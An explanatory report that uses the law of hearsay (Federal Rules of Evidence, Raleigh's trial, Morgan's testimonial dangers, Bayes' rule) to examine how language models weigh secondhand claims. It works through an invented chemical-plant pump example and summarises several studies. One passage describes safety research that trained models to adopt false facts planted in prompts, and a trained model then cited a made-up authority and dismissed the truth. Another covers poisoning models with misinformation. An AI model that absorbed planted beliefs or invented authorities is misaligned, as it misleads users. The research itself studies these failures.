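# What the law of hearsay can teach language models about weighing secondhand claims

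## What hearsay is, and how a language model comes to depend on it

Hearsay, in the law of evidence, is a statement that someone made outside the present hearing and that a party offers to prove that what it says is true. Suppose a lawyer wants to prove that Tom was in town, and a witness who did not see him testifies, "Susan told me that Tom was in town." Susan, who made the original statement, is called the declarant, and she is not in court. The lawyers can ask the witness whether she heard Susan correctly, but they can't ask Susan where she was standing, how well she knows Tom, or whether she had a reason to want people to think he was there. Courts in common-law countries, including England, the United States, Canada and Australia, have distrusted such statements for more than three centuries, and they have worked out in some detail when to allow them.

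A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and research assistants, is in much the same position as that court. It did not see Tom either. Almost all its information comes from text that people wrote elsewhere, and those people are rarely available to answer questions.

### The ban, the exceptions, and two different questions about evidence

Article VIII of the US Federal Rules of Evidence (Rules 801-807) sets out the modern American version of the hearsay rule. A statement can be spoken, written, or a gesture meant as an assertion, such as pointing at a suspect in a line-up. It is hearsay if the person did not make it while testifying at the current trial and a party offers it to prove that what it says is true. If a lawyer offers Susan's words only to show that she could speak, they are not hearsay.

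Rule 802 bars hearsay unless a statute or another rule allows it, but much hearsay is admitted. Courts make exceptions for certain classes of hearsay because the circumstances make them more trustworthy or because courts need them. Rule 803 lists twenty-three exceptions that apply whether or not the declarant could come to court. They include a cry at the moment of an accident, routine business records and, for questions of family history, the engraving on a ring. Rule 804 adds exceptions for declarants who are dead, too ill to attend, out of reach or unwilling to testify. Rule 807 covers statements that fit no listed exception but have enough other signs of trustworthiness and prove the point better than anything else the party could reasonably obtain.

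In a note published with these rules in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013), the drafting committee explained that a witness should ideally testify under oath, in front of whoever decides the facts, and subject to cross-examination. But the committee accepted that much evidence not given under these conditions "may be inherently superior to much that is", and that when the choice is between imperfect evidence and none, it would be folly always to choose none. Cross-examination is now the most important of the three conditions. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) adopted an amendment, effective 1 December 2026, under which a witness's earlier inconsistent statements are not hearsay even if the witness did not make them under oath. The witness is in court, so the lawyers can ask about them. The amendment did not change the basic definition of hearsay.

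All of this concerns admissibility, which is whether a court may consider a piece of evidence. Weight is how far the evidence should move belief once the court does consider it, and it comes in degrees. Evidence can deserve weight and still be inadmissible. In *R v Blastland* (1986), an English murder case, another man had talked about the killing of a boy before anyone had independently found the body. Most people would give that a good deal of weight, but the House of Lords held it inadmissible. A judge can also admit Susan's statement under some exception, and the jurors can then give it little weight because they don't trust her judgment.

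Legal systems also differ in whether they exclude hearsay or admit it and weigh it. English civil courts no longer exclude evidence just because it is hearsay. Under the Civil Evidence Act 1995, the judge instead decides how much weight to give it, considering factors such as whether the declarant spoke at the time of the events, whether anyone involved had a motive to misrepresent them, and how many people the story passed through. Sweden admits nearly all evidence and leaves the court to weigh it. The American rule, a ban with exceptions, is therefore one option among several, and a ban needs its own justification.

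### Raleigh's accuser

The standard story of why the common law grew so suspicious of hearsay begins with Sir Walter Raleigh's trial for treason in Winchester on 17 November 1603. The Crown charged Raleigh with plotting to put Arabella Stuart on the English throne with foreign money. The main evidence came from his alleged accomplice, Lord Cobham, who had accused him in an examination before the Privy Council and in a letter. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Crawford v. Washington* (2004) recounts that the prosecution had both statements read to the jury but did not produce Cobham. Raleigh argued that Cobham had lied to win the King's favour. He suspected that Cobham would retract the accusation in person, and demanded that he appear: "Call my accuser before my face." The judges refused, the jury convicted Raleigh, and the court sentenced him to death.

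In *The Arraignment and Conviction of Sir Walter Raleigh*, a copied account printed in London in 1648, Overbury reports that Raleigh asked that Cobham repeat the charge to his face so that he "might not be massacred by heersay". The same account contains a better example of hearsay than Cobham's confession. A man recently back from sea testified that a Portuguese gentleman in Lisbon had told him that Cobham and Raleigh would soon "make away" the new King. Nobody in the courtroom could say who this gentleman was or how he would know. His exact words are also uncertain, since another record of the trial has him talking about cutting the King's throat.

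When Raleigh demanded witnesses, one of the judges answered that many horse-stealers would escape if courts could not condemn without them. *Confrontation Clause Postscript* quotes this answer alongside a 1794 North Carolina case about a stolen horse. In that case, the prosecution offered an absent buyer's deposition, and the judges replied with a common-law rule "founded on natural justice".

The law changed slowly between those two dates. In 1696 the Court of King's Bench refused to admit a dead witness's examination because the defendant had not been present to cross-examine. By 1791 English courts were applying the same requirement in felony cases to statements that justices of the peace had taken before trial. Early nineteenth-century treatises state it as settled law, and in 1848 Parliament wrote it into a statute.

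Graham (2005), in *Confrontation Stories*, calls the conventional story that begins with Raleigh a "romantic myth". He argues that English common law never recognised a right of confrontation as such, and that Raleigh was asking for a proper trial by jury, not just a chance to cross-examine. The trial also bears more directly on an accused person's right to face the witnesses than on the hearsay rule, which covers civil cases as well. It is therefore safer to treat Raleigh's trial as an illustration of the problem than as the origin of the rule.

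Historians also disagree about why the hearsay rule arose, and this dispute matters more here. John Henry Wigmore, the American scholar whose treatise dominated the subject in the twentieth century, dated the rule's emergence to about 1675 to 1696. He thought it arose because judges feared that jurors would give too much weight to untested statements. Koch (2018), in *The Hearsay Rule's True Raison d'Etre*, argues instead that seven older rules gradually fused into one. Two of them seem to have appeared first in the courts of equity, where professional judges found the facts without a jury. On Koch's reading, judges excluded some kinds of hearsay because they thought them too unreliable to support anyone's decision, and others because judges, like jurors, need to see witnesses tested. On Wigmore's account, the rule corrects for a weakness of lay jurors, so it can help a language model only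 if the model shares that weakness. But if Koch is right, at least part of the rule concerns the evidence itself and applies to anyone who has to rely on it.

### Three routes into a model

Claims reach a language model by three routes, and they differ mainly in how much of the declarant survives the trip.

The oldest way a language model comes to depend on hearsay is through its training text. Developers train the model on a huge collection of writing, adjusting its parameters, the numbers that hold what it has learned, until it predicts text well. The trained model can't look things up in that collection. *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, says that models depend heavily on their training data but "do not access that data exactly". A model asked where Tom was may answer correctly with no record of whether the answer came from Susan, from Tom's mother or from a novel.

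*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026), a paper about when a model's outputs track the truth, predicts that the broad patterns of a practice, such as how people in a field usually talk, survive training more consistently than details about particular claims. Those details include the source's identity, the claim's provenance (the record of where it came from and who passed it on), and the facts that would have undercut the claim. On this view, a text-trained model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". This is a prediction, not a measured result, but if it holds, training is worst at preserving the details a cross-examiner would ask about first.

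The second route is context, the text a model reads while it answers. Context includes the user's own words, so a user who writes "my landlord says the boiler is safe" is a witness repeating what a declarant, the landlord, said. It also includes documents that a system searches for and gives the model to read before it answers, which is called retrieval. The declarant is more likely to remain identifiable in context, because a web page often carries a name, a date and links to its author's sources, though the model still has to use these details.

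*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) tested whether language models notice when many pages repeat a claim from a single weak source. The researchers invented places and facts so that models could not rely on their training, then wrote sets of web pages that repeat one claim. In their running example, every page gives 1204 as the founding date of a town called Veramoor, and the citations lead back to a single anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. GPT-4o-mini, a small older OpenAI model, reported the date as widely documented, while Anthropic's Claude Opus answered that it traced to one anonymous guess.

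The third route is a model's own earlier output, or another model's. An assistant in a long conversation rereads what it wrote an hour ago. A research system may have one model read the pages and a second write the answer from the first one's summary, so the second model works from a report of reports. Jiao and colleagues measured how much this can distort the answers. When they asked GPT-4o directly about a hundred claims with weak origins, it judged ninety-seven correctly. When the next step in the chain received only GPT-4o's written summary, seventy-six of the hundred answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own label to the summary reduced that number to three. GPT-4o had judged the provenance correctly but left it out of the summary, much as a witness might repeat what Susan said and forget to add that Susan was guessing. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the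 strongest ones in the study almost never made this mistake when they could read the pages themselves. But even a capable model cannot recover a warning that is missing from the only text it has.

Claims can also pass from one route to another. For example, someone posts a model's answer online, a search tool retrieves the post for another model, and a developer may later train a model on the post.

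### How far the analogy goes

Courts and language models both have to reach conclusions about things they did not observe, from statements whose makers they mostly cannot question. Lawyers have spent centuries listing the circumstances that make such statements more or less reliable, and some of that work probably applies to models too.

The hearsay rule relies on a judge deciding what jurors will hear, but a model has no separate jury. If it has to read a document to decide whether to disregard it, it has already read it. (A developer can put a filter in front of the model, which comes closer to the judge's role.) A model also has no opposing party. In a trial, somebody is paid to object to a secondhand statement and find out what is wrong with it, whereas a model usually has one user, who wants an answer and may prefer a particular one. Finally, a model may be able to run another search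 or ask the user a question, but it cannot summon the original speaker to testify under oath.

The legal definition is also too broad to help a model sort good evidence from bad, since it covers almost everything a model reads, including even the best written eyewitness account. A model that took the ban on hearsay literally could say very little. Jiao and colleagues evidently saw this problem, because they define the term more narrowly. They call a report "testimony" if it comes from a source that established the fact directly, and "hearsay" only once it has passed through someone who did not. Their distinction is useful, but this report uses "hearsay" in its legal sense.

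Knowing the law is not enough for a model either. *LegalBench* (2023), a set of legal reasoning tasks for language models, includes an exercise in applying the definition of hearsay. *Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* (2026) draws on that exercise and includes Susan and Tom among its examples. A model could label every case correctly and still tell its user, without qualification, that Tom was in town.

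A language model has one advantage over a court, which has to give a verdict, usually once and often on a few days' evidence. The model can qualify its answer with "probably", name the source it relied on, and change the answer when a new document turns up.

### The pump

An invented case will help test these ideas as they come up. After a fire at a chemical plant, a user asks an AI assistant whether a pump failed before the fire. A pump that the fire destroyed does not count. The fire happened after the model's training ended, so the assistant can learn about it only from what it retrieves. It finds the following.

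| Source | Who is speaking | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Forum post | An anonymous poster, quoting an unnamed engineer | The pump failed before the fire |
| Company statement | The company's press office | All equipment was working normally until the fire |
| Operator's admission | The operator on shift, in a letter to a colleague | The pump had stopped, and the operator had ignored the alarm |
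| Maintenance log | The technician who made the entry | The pump stopped two hours before the fire |
| Accident report | The company's lawyers, some weeks later | There is no sign that the pump failed before the fire |
| Twenty news articles | Various reporters, most of whom name no source | The pump failed before the fire |

A simple count gives twenty-three sources that report a failure and two that deny it. This count gives the technician and the anonymous poster equal weight, and it includes the twenty articles as twenty separate pieces of evidence, which they may not be.

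Before it reads any of the documents, the assistant puts the probability that the pump failed first at 0.2, or odds of one to four. The plant and the number are both invented. We can think of the number as the share of fires at similar plants in which a pump had failed beforehand, which is the only information the assistant has at this point.

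## The difference between a claim and the fact that someone made it

In the pump case, the forum post is very good evidence that someone claimed the pump failed before the fire, but much weaker evidence that it did. The hearsay rule depends on the difference between these two uses of the post. A language model needs to make the same distinction, or it will treat other people's claims as its own findings.

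### What the words are offered to prove

Under Rule 801(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, an out-of-court statement is hearsay if a party offers it "to prove the truth of the matter asserted in the statement". A quick test is to suppose that the statement is false and see whether it still helps that party. For example, a witness might testify that Susan said Tom was in town. If Susan was wrong, her words don't help show that Tom was there, so they are hearsay when offered for that purpose.

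Plenty of statements remain useful even if they are false. A man who sues a newspaper for calling him a thief has to prove that the newspaper printed the words, and he certainly isn't offering them as true. Or suppose a customer tells a shop manager that there is oil on the floor, and an hour later someone else slips. If the injured person wants to show that the manager had a warning and did nothing, the customer's words are not hearsay. If she wants to show that there was oil on the floor, they are. And when a lawyer who is contesting a will proves that the dead man used to announce "I am Napoleon", nobody is trying to establish that he was Napoleon. (If he had said "I believe that I am Napoleon", a strict reader could call it hearsay, since it asserts the very belief at issue. An exception for statements about one's own state of mind would then let it in.)

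A court in Malaya sentenced the defendant in *Subramaniam v Public Prosecutor* (1956) to death for possessing ammunition. His defence was that guerrillas had captured and threatened him, but the trial judge ruled that their words were hearsay and would not let him repeat them. The Privy Council in London quashed the conviction. A threat can frighten someone whether or not the speaker means it, so the defence needed to prove "not the truth of the statement, but the fact that it was made".

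In *Assertion and Hearsay*, US magistrate judge Lloret (2021) suggests that the hearsay rule singles out assertions because they strongly tend to persuade people of what they assert, and courts can't count on jurors to resist.

If that is right, the permitted uses carry a risk too. Jurors who hear about the oil only as proof of a warning may still come to believe there was oil, even if the judge tells them not to. Language models have shown a similar weakness. In *The SMeL Test* (2025), researchers gave models a reliable and an unreliable source and told them to ignore the unreliable one, but it still influenced summaries by every model they tested.

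For a model, the user's question corresponds to the party's purpose. If the user asks what people are saying about the fire, the forum post and the twenty articles are direct evidence, and the assistant can report them without knowing whether the pump failed. If the user asks whether the pump failed, the same pages are hearsay, and so is the maintenance log. But if the user asks whether the plant had any warning, the log's existence is part of the evidence, because an entry from two hours before the fire is a warning even if the technician was mistaken.

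### The letters to John Marsden

The definition is harder to apply when people reveal what they think without saying it. The classic case is *Wright v Doe d Tatham*, which reached the House of Lords in 1838. John Marsden, a Lancashire landowner, had left his estate to his steward, George Wright. Marsden's cousin, Admiral Sandford Tatham, argued that Marsden had not been mentally fit to make a will. Wright responded with letters written to Marsden decades earlier by several people who had died by the time of the trial. In one, a relative who had gone to America described the voyage. In another, a clergyman urged Marsden to have his attorney settle a dispute with the parish. None of the letters said that Marsden was sane, but Wright argued that nobody would write such letters to a man who couldn't understand them.

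The judges excluded the letters. The letters helped Wright only if the writers believed Marsden was sane and were right, and a letter saying "Marsden is sane" would have been hearsay. Baron Parke, one of the judges, compared sending them to the conduct of a ship's captain who inspects every part of a vessel and then sails in it with his family. The captain hasn't said whether the ship is seaworthy, but Parke thought his conduct was no more admissible on that question than his statement would have been.

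American federal law has since taken the opposite view. Rule 801 covers only words and conduct intended as an assertion, and the drafting committee reasoned that someone who isn't trying to communicate a belief is unlikely to be faking it. English law changed later. In *R v Kearley* (1992), police officers in a suspect's flat answered his telephone and heard one caller after another ask for drugs. The House of Lords held, by three votes to two, that the calls were inadmissible as evidence that he was a dealer, and Parliament reversed that result in the Criminal Justice Act 2003. Some American states also took the wider view of hearsay. Lloret notes that Maryland's highest court did so in 2005 and has since retreated. Lloret also objects to the usual name for these cases, "implied assertions", because the speaker presumes the fact rather than asserting it.

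Parke's captain has no reason to deceive anyone, and he is risking his family's lives on his opinion. But he may still have missed the rot in the hull, and nobody can ask him where he looked. Unlike a court, a model doesn't have to either admit or exclude his conduct as evidence, so it can treat him as sincere and still allow for a mistake.

The assistant still has to record the evidence correctly. Suppose it also finds an urgent order for a replacement pump, which someone at the plant sent an hour before the fire. The order doesn't mention a failure. If the assistant collects only explicit claims, it will miss one of the better pieces of evidence in the case. But if it writes "the plant said that the pump had failed", it will have invented a statement. It should record that the plant ordered a pump and when, and treat the failure as an inference, because there are other possible explanations,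 such as a replacement that someone had planned for weeks but forgotten to order until then.

Models may also pick up unstated beliefs in training. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports this effect and, in a check on six models, measured it as a shift of 14 to 23 percentage points on kinds of test item left out of the training. If this holds more widely, removing false statements from a training collection would not keep out the false beliefs of the people who wrote it.

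### Storing "S said p"

This suggests that when a source S claims that p, a model should store "S said p" rather than p alone.

A claim and the fact that someone made it can have very different probabilities. After reading the forum post, the assistant can be almost certain that a poster wrote that an engineer had said the pump failed, and still think the pump was probably fine. If it then writes "pump failed before the fire" in its notes, it has recorded the claim it doubts instead of the fact that someone made it.

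Storing only p also makes mistakes hard to undo. Suppose the poster admits the next day that there was no engineer. An assistant whose notes name the poster can find every conclusion that rested on the post and reconsider it. If the notes record only that the pump failed, the assistant can't tell from them that the admission is relevant. It also can't use them to answer a new question, such as who first blamed the pump. GPT-4o failed in this way in *LaunderBench*, where its summaries kept a claim but left out that it came from a single weak source.

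A model can meet the requirement by storing who made a claim, without naming the speaker in every answer. Naming them every time would be tiresome, since someone who asks for the boiling point of water probably doesn't want the name of a textbook. When thousands of people have checked a claim for themselves, it hardly matters who any one of them was. Speakers matter most when a claim is recent or disputed, or when it rests on one or two people, as most claims about the fire do.

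A model can follow this rule in its notes, summaries and messages to other models, but it can't choose to do so during training, when its developers' methods determine what it retains.

### Hearsay as an exam question

Language models can draw the legal distinction fairly well when asked. The hearsay exercise in *LegalBench* has 94 test questions, of which 41 describe hearsay and 53 don't. In one of the 53, a party tries to prove that Arthur knew English with evidence that he told Bill, in English, that he thought Mary had robbed the bank. This isn't hearsay because the party is using Arthur's words to show that he spoke English, not that Mary robbed the bank.

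*Structured Decomposition for LLM Reasoning* tested eleven models on these questions in December 2025, scoring them with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and is higher when a model finds more of the hearsay and raises fewer false alarms. When the models saw five worked examples and then answered directly, the average was 73.2% and the best score was 84.3%, from Gemini 2.5 Flash. A program that answered "hearsay" every time would get about 61%, so the average is respectable but not impressive. GPT-5 Nano, the smallest OpenAI model in the test, scored 47.2%, which is worse than that program. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average to 76.4%. These models are about a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

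The researchers also split the task in two. A model first identified the statement, where the speaker made it, what it claimed, and whether the party was using it to prove that claim. A logic program then applied the definition. This version averaged 75.9%, compared with 75.2% when the model drew the final conclusion itself. Since a program that can't make logical errors added so little, the models must mostly go wrong earlier, when they interpret the scenario.

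An exam question also gives the model a lot of help, because it identifies hearsay as the issue and specifies what the party wants to prove. A user who pastes in an email and asks what to do about the boiler provides neither piece of information.

### "Someone said that"

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, tested how models treat a reported claim when nobody mentions hearsay. Each item pairs a short description of a scene, taken from a photo caption, with a statement about the scene. The model gives the probability that the statement is true, and does so again in a separate conversation where one extra sentence makes the statement more or less likely. For instance, wet ground and umbrellas suggest that it has rained, but news of a water festival nearby would make rain less likely.

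Jhang introduced each extra sentence in two ways. The stated version put "Here is something else you learned" before it, and the reported version put "Someone said that" before it. The rest of the prompt was the same in both.

The main measure is how far the probability moved in the expected direction, averaged over one strengthening and one weakening sentence for each item. If the model starts at p₀, goes to p₊ after the strengthening sentence and to p₋ after the weakening one, then

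movement = ½[(p₊ − p₀) + (p₀ − p₋)] = ½(p₊ − p₋).

The starting probability cancels out. A model that gives 80% after the strengthening sentence and 40% after the weakening one has a movement of 20 points.

The formal study planned 23,400 answers across fifteen configurations, each a model together with a way of running it. In all fifteen, the stated sentences moved the probability in the expected direction, by 16.1 to 28.9 points on average. The reported wording reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in thirteen configurations. Of the other two, gpt-oss-120b moved 0.9 points less for reports and Qwen3.5-4B moved 0.6 points more, but neither difference was distinguishable from zero.

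Jhang also gives the reversal rate, which is how often the probability moved in the wrong direction, under both wordings for seven of the configurations. These are the three original configurations and four that Jhang later ran through a command-line tool.

| Configuration | Movement when stated (points) | Reduction when reported (points) | Reversals, stated | Reversals, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
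| Qwen3-8B | 18.6 | 2.0 | 14.6% | 17.3% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 20.0 | 4.8 | 16.3% | 22.1% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 9.2% | 11.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 | 16.3% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 7.9% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low effort | 26.6 | 4.1 | 6.2% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high effort | 28.3 | 4.1 | 5.0% | 7.9% |

The models clearly respond less to a claim when it is presented as a report, but the difference is modest. Across the thirteen configurations, this presentation reduced the claim's effect by between about a tenth and a little over a third. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, an anonymous remark counted for about 86% as much as something the model had supposedly learned. Before the formal runs, Jhang set five points as the smallest difference worth caring about, and only Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with a reduction of 8.9 points, was clearly above that.

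The study can't show that the models are too credulous. The people who wrote the extra sentences marked only whether each one should raise or lower the probability, not by how much, and nobody has collected human probabilities for the same items. The right discount also depends on who "someone" is. Most of the claims are harmless details about ordinary scenes, and a bystander would have little reason to lie about them, so a small discount may be sensible. Jhang tested only this one anonymous wording. Later sections cover experiments that state a source's accuracy rate or name a news outlet.

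There is better evidence that the discount is uneven. If a model just trusted "someone" less, its responses to strengthening and weakening sentences should shrink by similar proportions. In OLMo-2, the average response to strengthening sentences fell from 14.4 points to 4.7, while the response to weakening ones stayed at about 26. In gpt-6.1-sol, the response to weakening sentences fell more, from 24.7 points to 16.5, while the response to strengthening ones fell from 25.9 to 23.3. Jhang noticed these patterns after seeing the results and did not test them formally. In Gemini 3.8 Flash, more reasoning didn't change the average discount, which was 4.1 points at both effort settings.

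The reversals are harder to interpret. Jhang takes them to show that reporting a claim can change the direction of the movement as well as its size. One possible reason is that people who say "someone said that" are often hinting that they don't believe it, and models may have learned this from human writing. Another is that the model starts to reason about the fact that someone said the sentence, which the law distinguishes from whether the sentence is true.

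Random variation may explain part of the increase. Each probability came from a separate conversation, and when Jhang asked the two small local models the same question twice, their answers differed by 8 to 10 points on average. The less a report moves the probability, the more often this variation will carry it past the starting point. So even a perfectly regular discount would produce some extra reversals.

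Some items look like outright rejection. In one, the scene showed two college football players in a game, and the extra sentence claimed that the players were all ten years old. When Gemma 4 26B "learned" this, its probability for the statement about the scene fell from 80% to 0%. When someone merely said it, the probability rose to 100%. The model seems to have rejected the remark as incompatible with college football, which is reasonable, but it is less clear why the probability rose above its original 80%.

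Jhang also asked the models for five weighted estimates instead of a single number. In the five configurations that ran through command-line tools, the estimates were 6 to 11% more spread out after a report than after the same sentence stated as fact, as we would hope from a model that is less sure of hearsay. Four of the eight configurations that ran over a direct connection showed the same pattern. The two small local models did not, and the differences were mostly under two points, so they are weak evidence.

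### What training keeps of who said what

In Jhang's experiment, the prompt included the words "someone said." After training, a model has to answer without seeing the training text, so the question is whether it has retained anything about the speaker.

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, studied this with made-up names for famous people, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They first trained a 2.8-billion-parameter version of Pythia on definitions, which linked each made-up name to a person, and on separate questions and answers about the names. Each definition carried one of two random strings, which worked like the name of a source. One source's definitions always agreed with the answers, and the other's never did. They then trained the model on new definitions from both sources, without any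 questions about the new names. Afterwards, the model answered questions about those names better when the definition came from the source whose earlier definitions had agreed with the answers.

The difference was small but consistent, so ordinary training can take account of a source's record without anyone telling the model to. It can also give that record too much weight. When the good source was right 95% of the time and the bad one was wrong 95% of the time, the model learned false definitions from the good source more readily than true ones from the bad source.

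But the model doesn't seem to have kept the source's name. The researchers trained a simple classifier to identify which source had defined a made-up name, using the model's internal activity as it answered a question about that name. The classifier failed with the word order used in the main experiment, but succeeded when the made-up name came before the source's string. The failure suggests, but doesn't prove, that the source affected how much the model learned and then left no usable trace. Something similar happens to people. In a 1951 experiment that Jhang cites, Hovland and Weiss found that people discounted an untrustworthy source at first, but less so over time.

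Developers can train a model to remember its sources, though doing so has drawbacks. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, gave each of 100,000 synthetic documents an identifier. The documents contained facts about fictitious people, such as where they studied or worked. The researchers trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, then used half of them to teach it to answer questions and cite the identifier. They tested it on facts from the other half.

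When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could answer the questions but was poor at citing the source. One identifier at the end was enough if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it. When the identifier came after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for those its first choice among 100,000 documents was right 47.3% of the time. But repeating the identifiers made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary English. Each fact was also in exactly one document, whereas real claims can appear in thousands of documents that copy one another, and it isn't obvious which of them a model should cite.

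A less demanding method is to tell the model which website each document came from. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this by putting the web address before each training document, then leaving the addresses out for the last part of training so that the finished model could work without them. This made training up to 33% faster, and adding a suitable address to a prompt improved the model's performance and reduced harmful output. The model had therefore learned something about what kind of text to expect from what kind of site, which is useful but far from knowing which site made a particular claim. The paper also did not study how the method interacts with the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

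That later training may matter a good deal, because training can remove a model's habit of naming its source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, put false facts in a marked section of the prompt. When the original model, Qwen3-8B, went along with one, it almost always mentioned where the fact came from, so it was reporting "the prompt says p". The researchers wanted it to treat p as its own knowledge, because planting a false belief in a model is useful for some safety tests.

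To do this, they trained it on documents covering up to ten thousand false facts. Each document followed a statement of its fact in the marked section and treated that fact as true. They then tested false facts that the model hadn't seen before. On simple questions, the original model acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt in 9% of its answers. This rose to 65% after training on a hundred facts and 86% after ten thousand. One trained model used a planted fact in an unrelated debugging task, made up an authority to support it, and dismissed the truth as outdated. The models were more likely to keep naming the prompt as their source when the fact concerned an event after their original training, which they couldn't have known about otherwise. They also gave up the planted facts more easily under questioning than models trained at length on a single fact.

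Nobody trains an ordinary assistant this way on purpose, but ordinary web pages resemble the training documents in one respect. Most of their writers take the facts for granted and don't say who established them.

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents. At a dose of 1,000, the models gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8 to 100% of the time. Their decisions in a game that drew on the same information shifted less, by 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points compared with truthful training. In a test with real false posts about bushfires, models still claimed that people were under arrest for arson even when they no longer repeated the posts' inflated number. The misleading wording alone led models to claim arrests, even when the number in the training text stayed at 24.

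Tian and Rizoiu then tried to repair the damage with truthful corrections. The models again gave the right answer when asked directly, but the decisions they had based on the false answer did not recover.

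## Four ways a report can mislead, and how far it should move belief

After an assistant notes that an engineer said the pump failed, it still has to decide how much that report should change its belief about the pump. Lawyers recognize four ways such a report can mislead, and probability theory has a formula for the size of the change. Each of the four ways affects a number in the formula.

### From the words to the event

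*Some Suggestions for Defining and Classifying Hearsay* (Morgan, 1938) derives the list from what a juror must infer from ordinary testimony. Suppose a witness says that he saw D commit some act. The juror has to infer that the witness spoke those words, meant by them what people usually mean, believed them, and believed them because he had seen D do it. The juror can hear for herself what the witness said, but for everything else she depends on his perception, memory, choice of words and honesty.

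If the witness says instead that B told him about it, the juror depends on B for the same four things, and B isn't there. Lawyers call faulty perception, faulty memory, unclear wording and insincerity the testimonial dangers. Morgan therefore proposed to call a statement hearsay whenever the court would have to treat an absent speaker as a witness. He returned to the subject in a 1948 article, "Hearsay Dangers and the Application of the Hearsay Concept", which the drafters of the American rules later cited.

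Tribe (1974), in *Triangulating Hearsay*, arranged the four problems on a triangle, with the speaker's words at the lower left, the speaker's belief at the top, and the event at the lower right. A juror must infer the belief from the words, then the event from the belief. The first inference can fail because unclear wording or insincerity makes the words differ from the belief. The second can fail because faulty memory or perception makes the belief differ from the event. Tribe drew the triangle to explain which statements courts exclude, but it is just as useful for statements they admit. Temple Law School's *Hearsay*, a guide for trial lawyers, recommends using it to attack hearsay that the judge has already admitted.

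Tribe's own example resembles Baron Parke's captain, who sailed with his family. In 1971, when the US government was about to test a nuclear weapon at Amchitka, Alaska, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, James Schlesinger, told reporters that he was taking his wife and daughters to the site. This looks like good evidence that the test was safe, but conduct can be insincere too, at least when the person knows that reporters are watching. Schlesinger apparently wanted to calm people's fears, so he might have gone even if he had doubts. He might also have misread the safety data or forgotten some of it.

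Some uses of a statement involve only one side of the triangle. When a man's claim to be Napoleon is used to show what he believed, his eyesight and memory don't matter, but whether he was joking matters a great deal. By contrast, whoever sent the urgent order for a replacement pump was almost certainly sincere but could have misread a gauge.

The American drafters counted three dangers instead of four. Their note, which the U.S. Government Publishing Office prints with the rules, treats sincerity as an aspect of the other three. The Advisory Committee on Evidence's *Preliminary Note on Hearsay*, an early draft of the same material, explains why. If a witness claims to have seen something that he did not see, he had no perception of it, has no memory of it, and tells a story that doesn't relate the facts, whether he is lying or honestly confused. That is true, but it is a reason to distrust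 the witness equally in both cases, not to investigate them in the same way. Better lighting makes an honest mistake less likely but does nothing to prevent a lie. Four dangers are therefore more useful than three for a model that has to decide what to look up next.

### The engineer's statement

The forum poster says that an engineer said, "It failed before the fire." Retelling a story adds errors of its own, so we will assume for now that the poster quoted the engineer correctly.

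The words may not mean what they seem to. "It" could be the backup pump. "Failed" could mean that the pump stopped, that its pressure dropped below a limit, or that it did not pass an inspection in the spring, and "before the fire" fits all three. The engineer may also be lying, perhaps to protect a colleague who left a valve open by blaming the pump.

Suppose that the engineer meant that the pump stopped that afternoon, and sincerely believed it. The belief could still have formed in the days after the fire. The committee's early draft suggests asking whether what is in the witness's mind is "actually something constructed since the event", and an engineer who has read twenty news articles about a failed pump may well have constructed the memory from them. Finally, the engineer may have been mistaken at the time, since a gauge can read zero because the gauge itself is broken.

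Morgan thought that cross-examination was most valuable for exposing defects in observation and memory, which an honest witness can have without knowing it. Most people would probably think of lying first, but an assistant that asks only whether the engineer had a reason to lie misses the other three dangers.

### What the statement is worth

In a footnote, Tribe considered a strict behaviourist, who would ignore the speaker's mind and ask only how often the event has happened when someone says the words. Tribe doubted that this view was coherent, but he pointed out that even a behaviourist would want to know about the speaker's eyesight, use of language and tendency to lie, since these affect how strongly the words are correlated with the event. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given evidence, makes this exact.

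The rule is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.2 is odds of 0.2 to 0.8, or one to four. The rule is then

odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio,

where

likelihood ratio = P(report, if the claim is true) / P(report, if the claim is false).

The assistant began with a probability of 0.2 that the pump failed first. Suppose the engineer would say "it failed" with probability 0.8 if the pump did fail first, and 0.1 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.1 = 8. Multiplying the initial odds of 1 to 4 by 8 gives odds of 2 to 1, or a probability of about 0.67.

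Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of a thousand such fires, a pump failed beforehand in 200, and the engineer reports the failure in 160 of those. In the other 800, the engineer wrongly reports a failure in 80. The engineer therefore reports a failure in 240 fires and is right in 160 of them, or two thirds.

How far a report should move belief depends on how much more often the speaker makes it when it is true than when it is false. The 0.8 is the probability that the engineer blames the pump when the pump did fail, not the probability that the pump failed given the engineer's remark. For an engineer who blamed the pump after every fire, that probability would be 1.0, but so would the probability of blaming the pump when it had not failed. The ratio would be one, so the remark should not change anyone's belief about the pump.

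A report can be strong evidence even if its source misses most failures. If an engineer reports only 30% of pump failures, but reports a failure only 1% of the time when the pump is working, then a reported failure has a likelihood ratio of 30 and raises the probability of failure from 0.2 to 0.88.

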